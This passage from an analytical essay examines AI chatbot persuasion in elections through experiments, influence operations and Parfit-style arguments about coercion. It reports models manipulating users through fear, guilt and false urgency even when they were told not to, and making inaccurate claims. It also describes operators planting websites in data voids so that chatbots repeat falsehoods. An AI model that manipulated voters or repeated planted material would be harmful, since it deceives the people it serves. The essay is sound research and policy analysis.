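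Lin and colleagues also found large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. This result is the closest to the referendum in State B, because voters there also decide on a proposal rather than a candidate. Many people have no settled opinion on such proposals when a campaign starts.

The models relied mainly on relevant facts and evidence, and seldom used sophisticated psychological techniques. In all three countries, the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. The researchers had told the models to stay truthful, so that instruction doesn't guarantee that models will be accurate, or equally accurate for both sides.

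According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. They were therefore like the voters in variant 1, except that no foreign government was involved. The chatbot changed their minds even though they knew its purpose.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Comparing a new experiment with old advertising studies is risky because the participants and questions differ. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a campaign video in the same experiment. In August 2025, some of the American participants watched a 30- to 60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the issue with one of four chatbots.

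The researchers counted how many people supported the policy afterwards, so their percentages are not comparable with points on a 100-point scale. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. Chatbots that argued against a higher minimum wage also had a larger effect than a video advertisement, at 13.6 percentage points compared with 5.9. This second comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the minimum-wage video with a blank page, so the researchers had to adjust a figure from an earlier experiment.

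Part of the chatbots' advantage may be that people spend more time with them. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote more than 600 words, which take longer to read than the video takes to watch. A campaign might not care about the reason, but it can show a short video to people who never asked for it, whereas people have to choose to keep up a conversation.

In November 2025, the researchers tested newer models, which argued against whatever position each participant held. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive, with an effect of 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The team's previous study, which tested the older Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Newer models seem to be more persuasive, and developers have released stronger ones since these experiments.

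Chen and colleagues also cast some doubt on the importance of facts. They told some models to use facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in Britain. This made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Conversations with more sources and numbers didn't change opinions more. The largest changes came in conversations where the chatbot suggested an action, such as signing a petition, perhaps because chatbots suggest petitions to people who are already changing their minds.

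### Manipulative techniques and successful ones

The size of a shift in opinion isn't enough to tell whether the chatbot caused it fairly, so Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation directly. They define manipulation as harmful persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Like Raz, they distinguish manipulation from coercion.

They also think a chatbot that tries to frighten someone into a decision has treated that person badly, even if the attempt fails. They distinguish how often a model makes such attempts, which they call its propensity, from how successfully it changes beliefs or behaviour, which they call its efficacy.

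The experiments involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. For one group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques. For another, they gave it the goal without that instruction and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. A control group read one-sided arguments on cards.

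Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning other people
- making someone doubt their surroundings
- making someone doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

To measure behaviour as well as beliefs, the researchers asked participants to sign a petition and to donate part of their bonus to a civic organisation. Participants learned only afterwards that the organisation was fictitious.

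The model used at least one of the techniques in 30.3 percent of its replies on public policy when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent without such instructions. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs or signed the petition. Both did better than the cards on these measures, but neither significantly increased donations.

The instructions that didn't ask for manipulation resemble those of officials in State A who tell a model to win No votes and stick to the truth. About one reply in eleven was manipulative anyway, so these officials should expect some manipulation. They also have little to gain from ordering more of it, at least if State A's voters respond as these participants did.

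People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it maligned others or made users doubt their surroundings. The model might have used fear mainly with people who were already resisting, so fear itself may not have made the conversations less persuasive.

A more serious limitation is that efficacy includes every change of mind, even one caused by a good argument. The experiments suggest that a more manipulative chatbot isn't necessarily more successful, but they can't show how many people changed their minds because of manipulation.

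The results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing views less than the cards did. Participants in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. For example, on public policy they were more likely to sign or donate, even though their beliefs strengthened less. An experiment on British volunteers therefore may not predict how voters in State B would respond.

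### What a warning does

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate, that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. Participants then discussed housing with GPT-4.1 or another political question with Grok 4.5, and the model usually argued against their opinion.

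Without a warning, people's attitudes shifted by roughly eight points on average, though this varied greatly between topics. The warning reduced the shift by about 48 percent, and the true figure probably lies between 37 and 60 percent. Also telling some participants which side the model would take made no significant difference. The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

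The result only partly supports disclosure laws. A notice that says "You are talking to an AI system" gives much less information than this warning, which explains what the system may be trying to do. Participants also read the warning just before the conversation, whereas a voter who saw a similar notice three weeks earlier might have forgotten it.

The half of the effect that remains after the warning isn't necessarily a failure, because a warning shouldn't stop someone from accepting a good reason to change her mind. A warning that made people reject good and bad arguments equally would do some harm. Orchinik and Rand leave open whether theirs made people more discerning or only more sceptical. Their warning and the interface that Smith and colleagues tested both greatly reduced the chatbot's influence without stopping the conversation. The interface reduced it more, but the experiments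 differ too much to say which approach is better.

### A comparison with deliberation

Researchers need a standard for recognising when a change of mind is an improvement. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as that standard. In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced information. The citizens discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. The organisers then repeat the survey to see how opinions have changed. This standard doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which policy is right.

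Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls and had 4,088 people discuss them with one of six models. The models acted as discussion partners and were not instructed to persuade anyone. Opinions tended to shift in the same direction as they had in the polls. A control group that chatted about travel showed no such pattern, so the content of the discussion seems to have mattered. Half of the topics concerned chatbots, but the pattern also held for topics such as taxes and energy.

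The one clear difference was that the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans about 0.3 points closer together on a ten-point scale, while the conversations with chatbots hadn't. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that this may be because models tell users what they want to hear. Another possible reason is that a person alone with a chatbot never has to face anyone who disagrees.

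A similar shift doesn't prove that people had similar reasons for it. A manipulative chatbot could push opinion in the same direction as a fair discussion, and a truthful one could move it the other way by mentioning something the poll's briefing left out. The results are a reason not to treat all chatbot influence as harmful, but they are much weaker evidence about State A's agents, which would be trying to win support for one side.

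### From paid surveys to real campaigns

Nearly all of these participants took part in paid surveys. Those in the British experiments talked for longer than they had to, which suggests some real interest, but they were paid to start. The chatbot that researchers advertised on Meta's platforms attracted very few people. Hackenburg and colleagues recognise that long conversations full of information, which are the most persuasive, may also be the hardest to get people to have.

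Some voters might start such a conversation themselves. In March 2026, Verasight's *2026 Client Omnibus Survey* (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how comfortable they would be using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate in the midterm elections. Among people aged 30 to 49, 48 percent said they would be very or somewhat comfortable, compared with 22 percent of those aged 65 or over. Respondents were presumably thinking of a chatbot they would consult, not one a foreign government had sent them.

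The participants also heard only one side and answered questions immediately afterward. In a real referendum, a voter who talks to State A's agent may argue with her sister and hear from the alliance's supporters over the next two days. Their arguments might cancel out much of the agent's effect, even if they don't know what it told her. An experiment could test this by letting participants talk to models on both sides, or by having a rival attack the first model's neutrality.

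The effects also fade. A month after their conversations with GPT-4o, the British participants kept 36 to 42 percent of the original shift. That is impressive for a chat of a few minutes, but a campaign that spoke to voters a month before the referendum would have lost more than half of its effect by polling day. State A could contact people again, but these experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether voters get tired of them. The experiments also don't include anything like the three weeks of friendly attention in variant 4.

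No experiment of this kind observes how people vote. Lin and colleagues also reported effects on voting likelihood and vote choice, but these came from survey answers, which can differ from what people do at the polls. In countries that make turnout records available, researchers could check whether participants voted, but the secret ballot prevents them from checking whom participants voted for.

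### Could the participants have resisted?

None of these results suggests that participants were unable to resist. In the November 2025 experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had its largest effect when it argued for a policy with people who opposed it, raising the share who then supported the policy by about 26 percentage points. That is a lot for one conversation, but far from the near-total success that would suggest a technique that works whatever the message says. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a paragraph of warning halved the effect, which would be strange if participants' judgement had played no part.

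The evidence doesn't settle whether people can resist AI persuasion, because participants had little reason to try. Moving a slider from 40 to 50 after an interesting chat about housing had no consequences for them. A more direct test would pay people to keep their original opinion, or ask them to prepare counterarguments first. If their opinions still shifted just as far, there would be some reason to doubt that they could resist. Even then, researchers would have to rule out that the participants had heard a good argument.

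A conversation can be unfair even if people can resist it. Someone who hears 22 claims in a few minutes can't check them all, and in the most persuasive conditions about six or seven would be inaccurate. She can still reject the conclusion, but she has no good way to judge the evidence for it. Her complaint would be about deception or carelessness rather than coercion.

Averages could also hide a small group of people who are much easier to influence than everyone else. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people for future research. Such an experiment would be hard to run ethically, because researchers would have to look for people's weak points and exploit them. The existing evidence is therefore least informative about people like the anxious man and the lonely man in variant 4.

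## What documented influence operations did

Investigators can often estimate a covert influence operation's reach, meaning how many people or outlets its material got to, but they can seldom measure its effect, meaning how much it changed what people believed or did. Researchers who pay people to talk to a chatbot can measure effect because they know who received the message and have a control group. A covert campaign has to find its own audience, and usually nobody knows what that audience would have thought otherwise.

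The table compares six cases. Its second column lists the party that investigators hold responsible, a judgment made by a lower standard than the legal test for attributing conduct to a state.

| Operation | Who ran it | Use of AI | Reach | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency, United States, 2016 | A Russian company; well established | No generative AI | Up to 126 million people on Facebook | None detected among Twitter users |
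| Social Research Center, Latin America, 2026 | Russians, according to OpenAI; no agency identified | Internal reports, some forgeries | Fact-checks and official denials | Not measured |
| False journalists, 2025–2026 | Iranians, according to OpenAI; perhaps a firm for hire | Editing articles, writing pitches and comments | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | Not measured |
| Video about James Talarico, Texas, 2026 | Probably Storm-1516, a group linked to Russia | Video probably AI-generated | Over 850,000 views in a day, plus chatbot answers | Not measured |
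| False local news sites, 14 US states, 2026 | Unknown | Pages written for AI systems to find | At least one chatbot citation | Not measured |
| GoLaxy, Taiwan and Hong Kong | A Chinese company, according to leaked documents; it denies this | Profiles and personas, according to the documents | Unknown | Not measured |

### Russia's campaign in 2016

The Internet Research Agency was a St Petersburg company owned by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. Its employees posed as Americans on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter and built followings around causes such as gun rights and racial justice. During the 2016 presidential campaign they mostly supported Donald Trump or attacked Hillary Clinton. The attribution is unusually strong because American prosecutors named individual employees in a 2018 indictment and Prigozhin said in 2023 that he had founded the company.

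Facebook estimated that up to 126 million people may have received at least one of the agency's posts over about two years. This is a generous measure of reach because it includes people who scrolled past a single post without reading it.

For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during 2016 and worked out which Russian posts could have appeared in their feeds. In the last month of the election campaign, users could have seen an average of about four such posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media. A small minority received most of the Russian posts, and strong Republicans, who were likely to vote for Trump anyway, received far more than other people. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes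 in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

The study didn't cover Facebook or Instagram, or the emails that Russian military intelligence stole from Democrats and leaked. It recorded which tweets appeared in a person's feed but not whether the person read them. A sample of this size also can't rule out a very small effect, which could have mattered because fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the election. The study is good evidence that Russian tweets didn't transform American opinion, but it doesn't settle whether the whole Russian effort changed the outcome.

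The agency did get some people to act. In May 2016, two of its Facebook pages, one for Texan nationalists and one for Muslims, called opposing rallies outside the same Islamic centre in Houston. People turned up to both, though only a few dozen. They presumably already held the views they rallied for, but the agency deceived them about who had invited them.

### A research centre and seven false journalists

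In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns whose operators had used ChatGPT. The Russian campaign ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on India's relations with Latin America. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the centre's supposed leader, Mia Clark, was an invented persona. Its staff in Latin America were real people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and they produced most of what the centre published.

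The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. They released fake recordings in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. They also interfered in local politics. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off the water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

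According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators reported that they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one such event took place. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry for people who profess support for Bandera.

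ChatGPT played a modest part in the campaign. The operators used it mostly to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work. OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to a Russian government agency, but it found signs of a connection to Politology, an organisation that reportedly took over from Prigozhin's influence operations. For example, the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. This suggests a connection, but people can research an organisation without working for it.

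The Iranian operators depended more on AI. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to pitch them to editors under seven false names. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026 and that one of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers. Some articles didn't have to get past an editor, because one of the false authors posted on the American political site Daily Kos, in a community section where anyone can publish without review. But the Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, published at least 21 articles by four of the false authors.

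The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI found that false stories placed in established outlets generally reached more people than fake accounts did. AI made both the articles and the comments easy to write, but the articles ran in outlets that already had readers.

OpenAI rates operations from one to six according to how far their material spreads. Most campaigns it tracks get a one or two, but it gave the Russian campaign a five and the Iranian one a four. It gave a one to an earlier campaign of Chinese origin that falsely claimed someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data, because the posts stayed on one platform and mostly got no response.

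Even a high rating is weak evidence of an operation's effect. Bolivia's denial proves that the story about the water reached the government and worried it, but not how many people in La Paz believed the recording or whether anyone joined the protests because of it. The operators' own reports are also unreliable, because the operators sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused. The best-documented effects are again small and concrete. A school held an event and researchers took jobs because they were mistaken about who they were dealing with.

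False fronts can also be much cruder. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* describes the International Burke Institute, which appears to be central to another Russian operation that used ChatGPT. The institute's website listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it, and much of its academic work seems to be copied.

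### Planting material for chatbots

An operator can also try to reach voters through a chatbot they already use. False material may enter a model's training data, or the chatbot may find it when searching the web to answer a question. Searching is faster, since a new page can appear in answers within hours. The operator can do this without an account with the AI company and without the company knowing that the operator exists.

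This works best where few reliable pages answer the question, a gap that researchers call a data void. Data voids form around breaking news, which journalists haven't had time to check, and obscure local races, which they may never cover. In *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, Drozdiak (2026) notes that many mainstream media companies also stop AI companies from collecting their articles for copyright reasons, which leaves propaganda with less competition.

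In October 2026, the Israeli security firm VisionHeight described a network of websites that seem designed to influence AI chatbots' answers. Johnson (2026) reports in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* that the sites had names such as "Peach State Bulletin" and posed as local news or opinion sites. They stated hundreds of times, with small variations, that a certain candidate was the stronger choice for voters who cared about housing, taxes or some other issue. Few people would choose to read such pages, but they closely match the questions a voter might ask a chatbot. The sites cited one another, which made each look better established. Their owners had also explicitly given access to the software that major American AI companies use to collect web pages.

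VisionHeight first counted 37 websites in six states, then extended the count to at least 14 states and 460 pages. The targets included congressional seats, judicial appointments and local offices. The firm doesn't know who built the network, which could be the work of a foreign government, a domestic campaign or a marketing company. VisionHeight confirmed that Perplexity, an AI search service, cited one of the pages as its first source for an answer, but nobody has reported how many voters saw such an answer or whether it changed anyone's choice.

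The video about James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, reached far more people. It appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in the state, and showed a man who claimed to be a former student of Talarico's and accused him of misconduct. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported that the real person whose name the video used said he was not the man in it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

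NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, tested several chatbots almost 24 hours after the video's release. When asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did the AI summary in Google's search results, which cited pages that didn't mention the accusation. Voters who asked this question had probably heard the rumour already, so the chatbots more likely confirmed it than introduced it. That may still matter a great deal, because someone who checks a suspicious video is trying not to be fooled.

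The video's makers may have been targeting only X and benefited when AI systems picked up the story. The local news sites are much better evidence that someone deliberately planted stories for chatbots, although it isn't known who wrote them.

Researchers have linked the video to Russia but haven't proved the link. The analysis company Graphika and others connected it to Storm-1516, which had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, in 2024. In MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), Darren Linvill of Clemson University explains that accounts sharing the new material had also shared Storm-1516's earlier work. Hany Farid of Dartmouth College judged that AI had probably generated the video, and called a related video about Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio, a "fairly low-tech fake".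 The federal cybersecurity agency, which had publicly identified Russian videos in earlier elections, did not respond to a request for comment. Drozdiak reports that the Trump administration had by then dismantled two other federal offices that worked on foreign influence, saying they curtailed free speech. Voters therefore depended largely on academics and private companies to identify who was behind such material.

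Tests of how often chatbots repeat propaganda give very different results. Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) describes a NewsGuard audit in which ten chatbots, tested with 57 prompts, repeated Russian disinformation 32 percent of the time. Drozdiak cites a July 2026 report in which chatbots presented a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries, or about one in six. But NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots did "surprisingly well" on 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods.

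These tests can't be compared to show a trend, because they used different questions and tools. They all asked about known falsehoods, so their percentages don't apply to ordinary conversations about politics. The age of the falsehood may explain part of the contrast between NPR's test and the Talarico case. NPR asked about stories that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, which fact-checkers had already addressed by the time of the test. The Talarico video was one day old. If this explanation is right, planting falsehoods will work best in the last days before a vote, when a correction has the least time to spread.

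### What GoLaxy's documents establish

None of these operations is known to have tailored messages to individual voters. The best-known evidence of an attempt to do so comes from documents leaked from the Chinese company GoLaxy. In 2025, Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University published findings from 399 pages of them.

The documents describe a system that can collect people's posts, infer their beliefs and weaknesses, and send them tailored messages from realistic false accounts. These claimed abilities may be overstated, since companies that sell to governments have reason to exaggerate. Cambridge Analytica may have done so when its chief executive boasted of a model that could predict the personality of every American adult.

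The documents also indicate that GoLaxy held profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. This evidence is stronger, but it is only evidence of data collection. A company can keep a file on a senator without sending the senator anything, and journalists and lobbyists keep such files too.

The documents suggest that GoLaxy used its system in Hong Kong and around Taiwan's 2024 election. GoLaxy denied to The New York Times that it had built a bot network or a psychological profiling system, or done any work related to elections. Proving personalised targeting would require matching a profile to a message that a real person received. Proving that the targeting worked would also require comparing that person with similar people who got an ordinary message. There is no public evidence of either kind. Variant 4, in which State A writes to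 the anxious man about missiles late at night, is therefore a plausible use of a system that a company has apparently designed, but it has no confirmed precedent.

AI has at least become useful for planning influence campaigns. DiResta reports that Iranian state propagandists have used Claude to draft the doctrine for theirs. Better planning could improve an operation even if people wrote every message, but outsiders would find AI's contribution almost impossible to measure.

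### Has AI changed election results?

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that researchers, politicians and journalists have overestimated generative AI's influence on elections. Many had predicted disaster for 2024, when a large part of the world voted. Simon and Altay conclude that AI mattered much less that year than traditional influences, including politicians' willingness to lie.

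They give five reasons. Persuading large numbers of people is difficult with any tool. Campaigns struggle to reach their audience because people have so much else to read and watch. There is little evidence that AI-driven targeting works well. Voters' party loyalties, social groups and economic circumstances usually outweigh what they see online. And people decide for themselves whom to trust, often preferring their own experience to a stranger's message.

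Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. Their nine new experiments gave the same average. In another experiment, an eight-month online advertising campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters had only small effects on turnout. Researchers also removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates.

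Chatbots could be more persuasive than advertisements outside the laboratory and still change few votes. They changed more minds than a campaign video in the experiment Kalla later took part in, but the video also had a sizeable effect there, even though advertising seems to do very little in real general elections. The field experiments are a less reliable guide to a referendum like State B's, where voters can't simply follow their usual party's candidate.

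In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) agree that generative AI didn't cause the widespread catastrophe some had feared in 2024, but warn against mistaking this for stability. An argument based on 2024 covers only that year's technology and tactics, and campaigns had changed both by the 2026 midterms.

Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026). The multiple is large mainly because the 2024 figure was so small, at most about $62,000. The $187 million is a little over 1 percent of the more than $15 billion that Simon and Altay give for the whole 2024 cycle.

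Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90 percent of the AI-generated advertisements, and the Republicans then suffered heavy losses. Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won his race. These results fit Simon and Altay's view but don't confirm it, because the Republicans might have lost more or fewer seats without the advertisements, and Talarico might have won by a larger margin if nobody had seen the video. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology.

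The foreign campaigns are even harder to assess. People familiar with US intelligence told Drozdiak that Russian actors were trying to discredit members of Congress who supported Ukraine, while Iranian actors were trying to undermine faith in the electoral system. If the Iranian efforts succeeded, the effect might therefore show up years later in surveys of trust and never in the result of a particular race. The same people said there was no evidence that foreign actors were targeting voting infrastructure or trying to interfere with vote counts.

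Chatbots weaken one of Simon and Altay's five reasons, which is that campaigns have trouble getting people's attention. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate is already paying attention, and roughly half of American adults now use chatbots. Operators who control the pages a chatbot draws on have a new way to reach people, but only those who ask the right question and get an answer based on a planted page. The other four reasons still apply once the chatbot answers.

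The midterms therefore give little reason to think that AI has decided elections, but they don't rule out that it could. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) likewise finds that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness remain open. Domestic campaigns could answer some of them. A party that uses AI agents to text voters could leave out a randomly chosen group, then use public records to compare turnout and surveys to compare opinions. This would show how much AI conversations affect turnout and opinions in a real election where the other side is also campaigning, though it wouldn't directly measure the effect of a secret foreign operation.

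## Whether many small influences add up to coercion

Researchers have not found an election that AI conversations decided, but one is easy to imagine. Suppose State A's agents talk with two million voters and change a few of their votes, and the alliance loses by fewer votes than the agents changed. Many people in State B would feel that State A had made the decision for them, even if nobody could name a voter it had forced to do anything.

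### The aggregation argument

We can turn this feeling into an argument:

1. State A's agents coerce no individual voter.
2. The small effects of their conversations add up and decide the result.
3. If another state decides the result of a referendum, the state that holds the referendum loses control of its choice.
4. Taking away a state's control of such a choice coerces that state.

It follows that State A has coerced State B.

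State A could coerce a country without coercing anyone who lives there, because groups can have properties that their members lack. In *What We Together Do*, Derek Parfit (1988) notes that people can be strong together even if each is weak, though they can't be young together if each is old. Similarly, hackers who change the vote totals coerce State B without pressuring any voter.

Premise 4 is the control model from Milanovic's *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law*. Governments disagree about the details, but the argument depends on a premise like this, so we will assume it here.

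Premise 1 is false if the agents threaten voters, but true if they only argue, even under false identities. An honest argument doesn't coerce a voter even slightly, so there is no coercion to add up across two million honest conversations. If State A has coerced anyone, it is State B, and the argument for that has to come from premises 2 and 3.

### How far a campaign could move the result

A rough estimate needs three numbers: the share of voters the agents reach, the share of those voters who switch to No, and the share of those switches that last until polling day. Multiplying them gives the change in No's share of the vote, and the margin changes by twice that amount.

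Suppose the agents reach 20 percent of the ten million voters, 2.5 percent of those they reach switch to No, and 40 percent of the switches last. Then 50,000 voters switch at first, and 20,000 of them still favor No on polling day. No's share rises by 0.2 percentage points, and the margin narrows by 0.4 points, or 40,000 votes. The alliance still wins, by 51.8 percent to 48.2.

These inputs are only illustrative, so the table varies them, using the lowest and highest effects that Chen and colleagues measured for any chatbot in their August 2025 experiment. GPT-4.1 had the lowest, raising opposition to a higher minimum wage by 11.7 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest, raising support for cheaper tuition for illegal immigrants by 22.4 points.

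| Assumptions | Voters reached | Switch to No at first | Share that lasts | Rise in No's share | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 20% | 2.5% | 40% | 0.2 points | 40,000 votes |
| Lowest chatbot effect | 20% | 11.7% | 40% | 0.9 points | 187,000 votes |
| Highest chatbot effect | 20% | 22.4% | 40% | 1.8 points | 358,000 votes |
| Highest effect, few people reached | 1% | 22.4% | 40% | 0.1 points | 18,000 votes |
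| Lowest effect, on the eve of the vote | 20% | 11.7% | 100% | 2.3 points | 468,000 votes |

Only the scenario in the last row would overturn the alliance's lead of 400,000 votes, and it requires State A to hold two million conversations the day before the referendum. Reach and timing therefore matter at least as much as how persuasive the model is. The 1 percent reach is close to the response researchers got when they advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms. The 40 percent figure is close to the share of their opinion change that British participants kept after a month.

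However, attitude points don't measure votes. The effects in the table come closer because they are increases in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, but they are probably still too high for a real referendum. They count someone who moved from indifference to slight agreement the same as a complete convert, and ordinary campaigning has had almost no average effect on which candidate people choose in American general elections. The 40 percent figure also comes from a different experiment that used a different measure.

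### Close votes and landslides

Premise 2 could still be true if the vote was close. The alliance might have won by 30,000 votes without the agents, but with them it loses by 10,000. If the same agents have the same conversations in a country where the alliance is ahead by 400,000, the alliance still wins. According to the aggregation argument, State A has coerced the first country but not the second, although it did exactly the same thing in both. Nobody could have known on polling day whether the campaign was coercive, because that depended on the count.

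Results often matter in law in this way. A man who shoots someone dead has committed murder, while one who shoots and misses has committed only attempted murder. Parfit thinks that the second man's good luck doesn't make him deserve less blame, though there may be practical reasons to punish him less. But whichever view we take of luck, firing at a person is wrong whether or not the bullet hits. State A's honest agents haven't done anything comparable. If their conversations were permissible when they took place, a close vote count afterwards can't make them coercive.

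Wheatley's test avoids the problem with landslides because it depends on an operation's purpose, not on the margin of victory. But it still needs a separate account of which methods are wrong.

Honest domestic campaigns can decide close votes too. If a teachers' union in State B sends voters accurate messages that move the margin by 40,000 votes, and the final gap is 10,000, the union might have decided the referendum. A minister's bad interview or heavy rain in the north might have decided it too. Nobody would conclude that State B had lost control of its referendum to the union.

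A defender of the aggregation argument can answer that the union's members are citizens of State B and State A's officials are not. That is a good reason to treat the two campaigns differently, but it is an objection to foreign involvement and has nothing to do with adding up small effects. It would apply equally to a single speech by State A's president that moved 40,000 votes, and most governments that have commented on persuasion would allow that speech.

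The main weakness of premise 3 is that deciding a result isn't the same as controlling it. If eight judges are split four to four, the ninth decides the case, but she doesn't control the court, because she would have lost if the others had united against her. Likewise, 40,000 votes decide a referendum only when the other votes are almost tied. The hackers who change the totals do control the result, because they can choose the winner in advance and get that result however people vote.

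Agents would give State A something close to this power if they could reliably produce either result, whatever the merits of the alliance. The models that Chen and colleagues tested in November 2025 changed minds on both sides, which is some evidence that chatbots can persuade in either direction. But a skilled debater can do this too. This finding would be more worrying if the chatbots had done equally well when an opponent was allowed to answer.

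### Small effects and large harms

Small effects can still matter. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that people make serious moral mistakes by ignoring them. One such mistake is to ignore tiny chances. A nuclear engineer shouldn't ignore a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe, especially if many components each carry that risk every day.

State A's chance of deciding the referendum may not be tiny. Suppose its forecasters consider every result from 46 to 54 percent for the alliance equally likely. A campaign that shifts the vote by 0.2 points changes the winner if the alliance would otherwise have received between 50 and 50.2 percent. That is 0.2 points of an eight-point range, or a one in 40 chance. If State A's method is wrongful, this chance makes the wrong much more serious, whatever the final count.

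Parfit's best-known example concerns effects that nobody can notice. A thousand torturers each have one victim. Every day, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and although no single turn makes a noticeable difference, his victim ends up in severe pain. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and thinks they act just as wrongly as they used to.

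In 1984, Parfit gave two possible explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. Each may add an unnoticeable amount to the pain of a thousand people, which makes a large total, or each may act wrongly because he belongs to a group that together causes great suffering. Parfit recommended the second explanation because it doesn't require anyone to believe in unnoticeable pain. In his 1988 draft, he changed his mind and argued that we never need to appeal to what a group does together, because the effects of each person's own act are enough.

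This disagreement hardly matters for State A, which is responsible for all two million conversations, like the old kind of torturer who turned one switch a thousand times. It matters more if State A pays a thousand influencers to post one misleading video each. An influencer might say, probably truthfully, that the result would have been the same without his video. That wouldn't excuse him on either of Parfit's explanations if the videos together did serious harm and he knew about the others.

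But small effects add up to a large effect of the same kind, whether they are harms or benefits. In another of Parfit's cases, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, which carries it to a thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint more, yet together the donors relieve a great deal of suffering. So before adding up the effects of State A's conversations, we have to know what each one does to the voter. A true and relevant argument may help her. A false identity deceives her, which wrongs her a little, and two million false identities add up to a serious wrong that is still deception.

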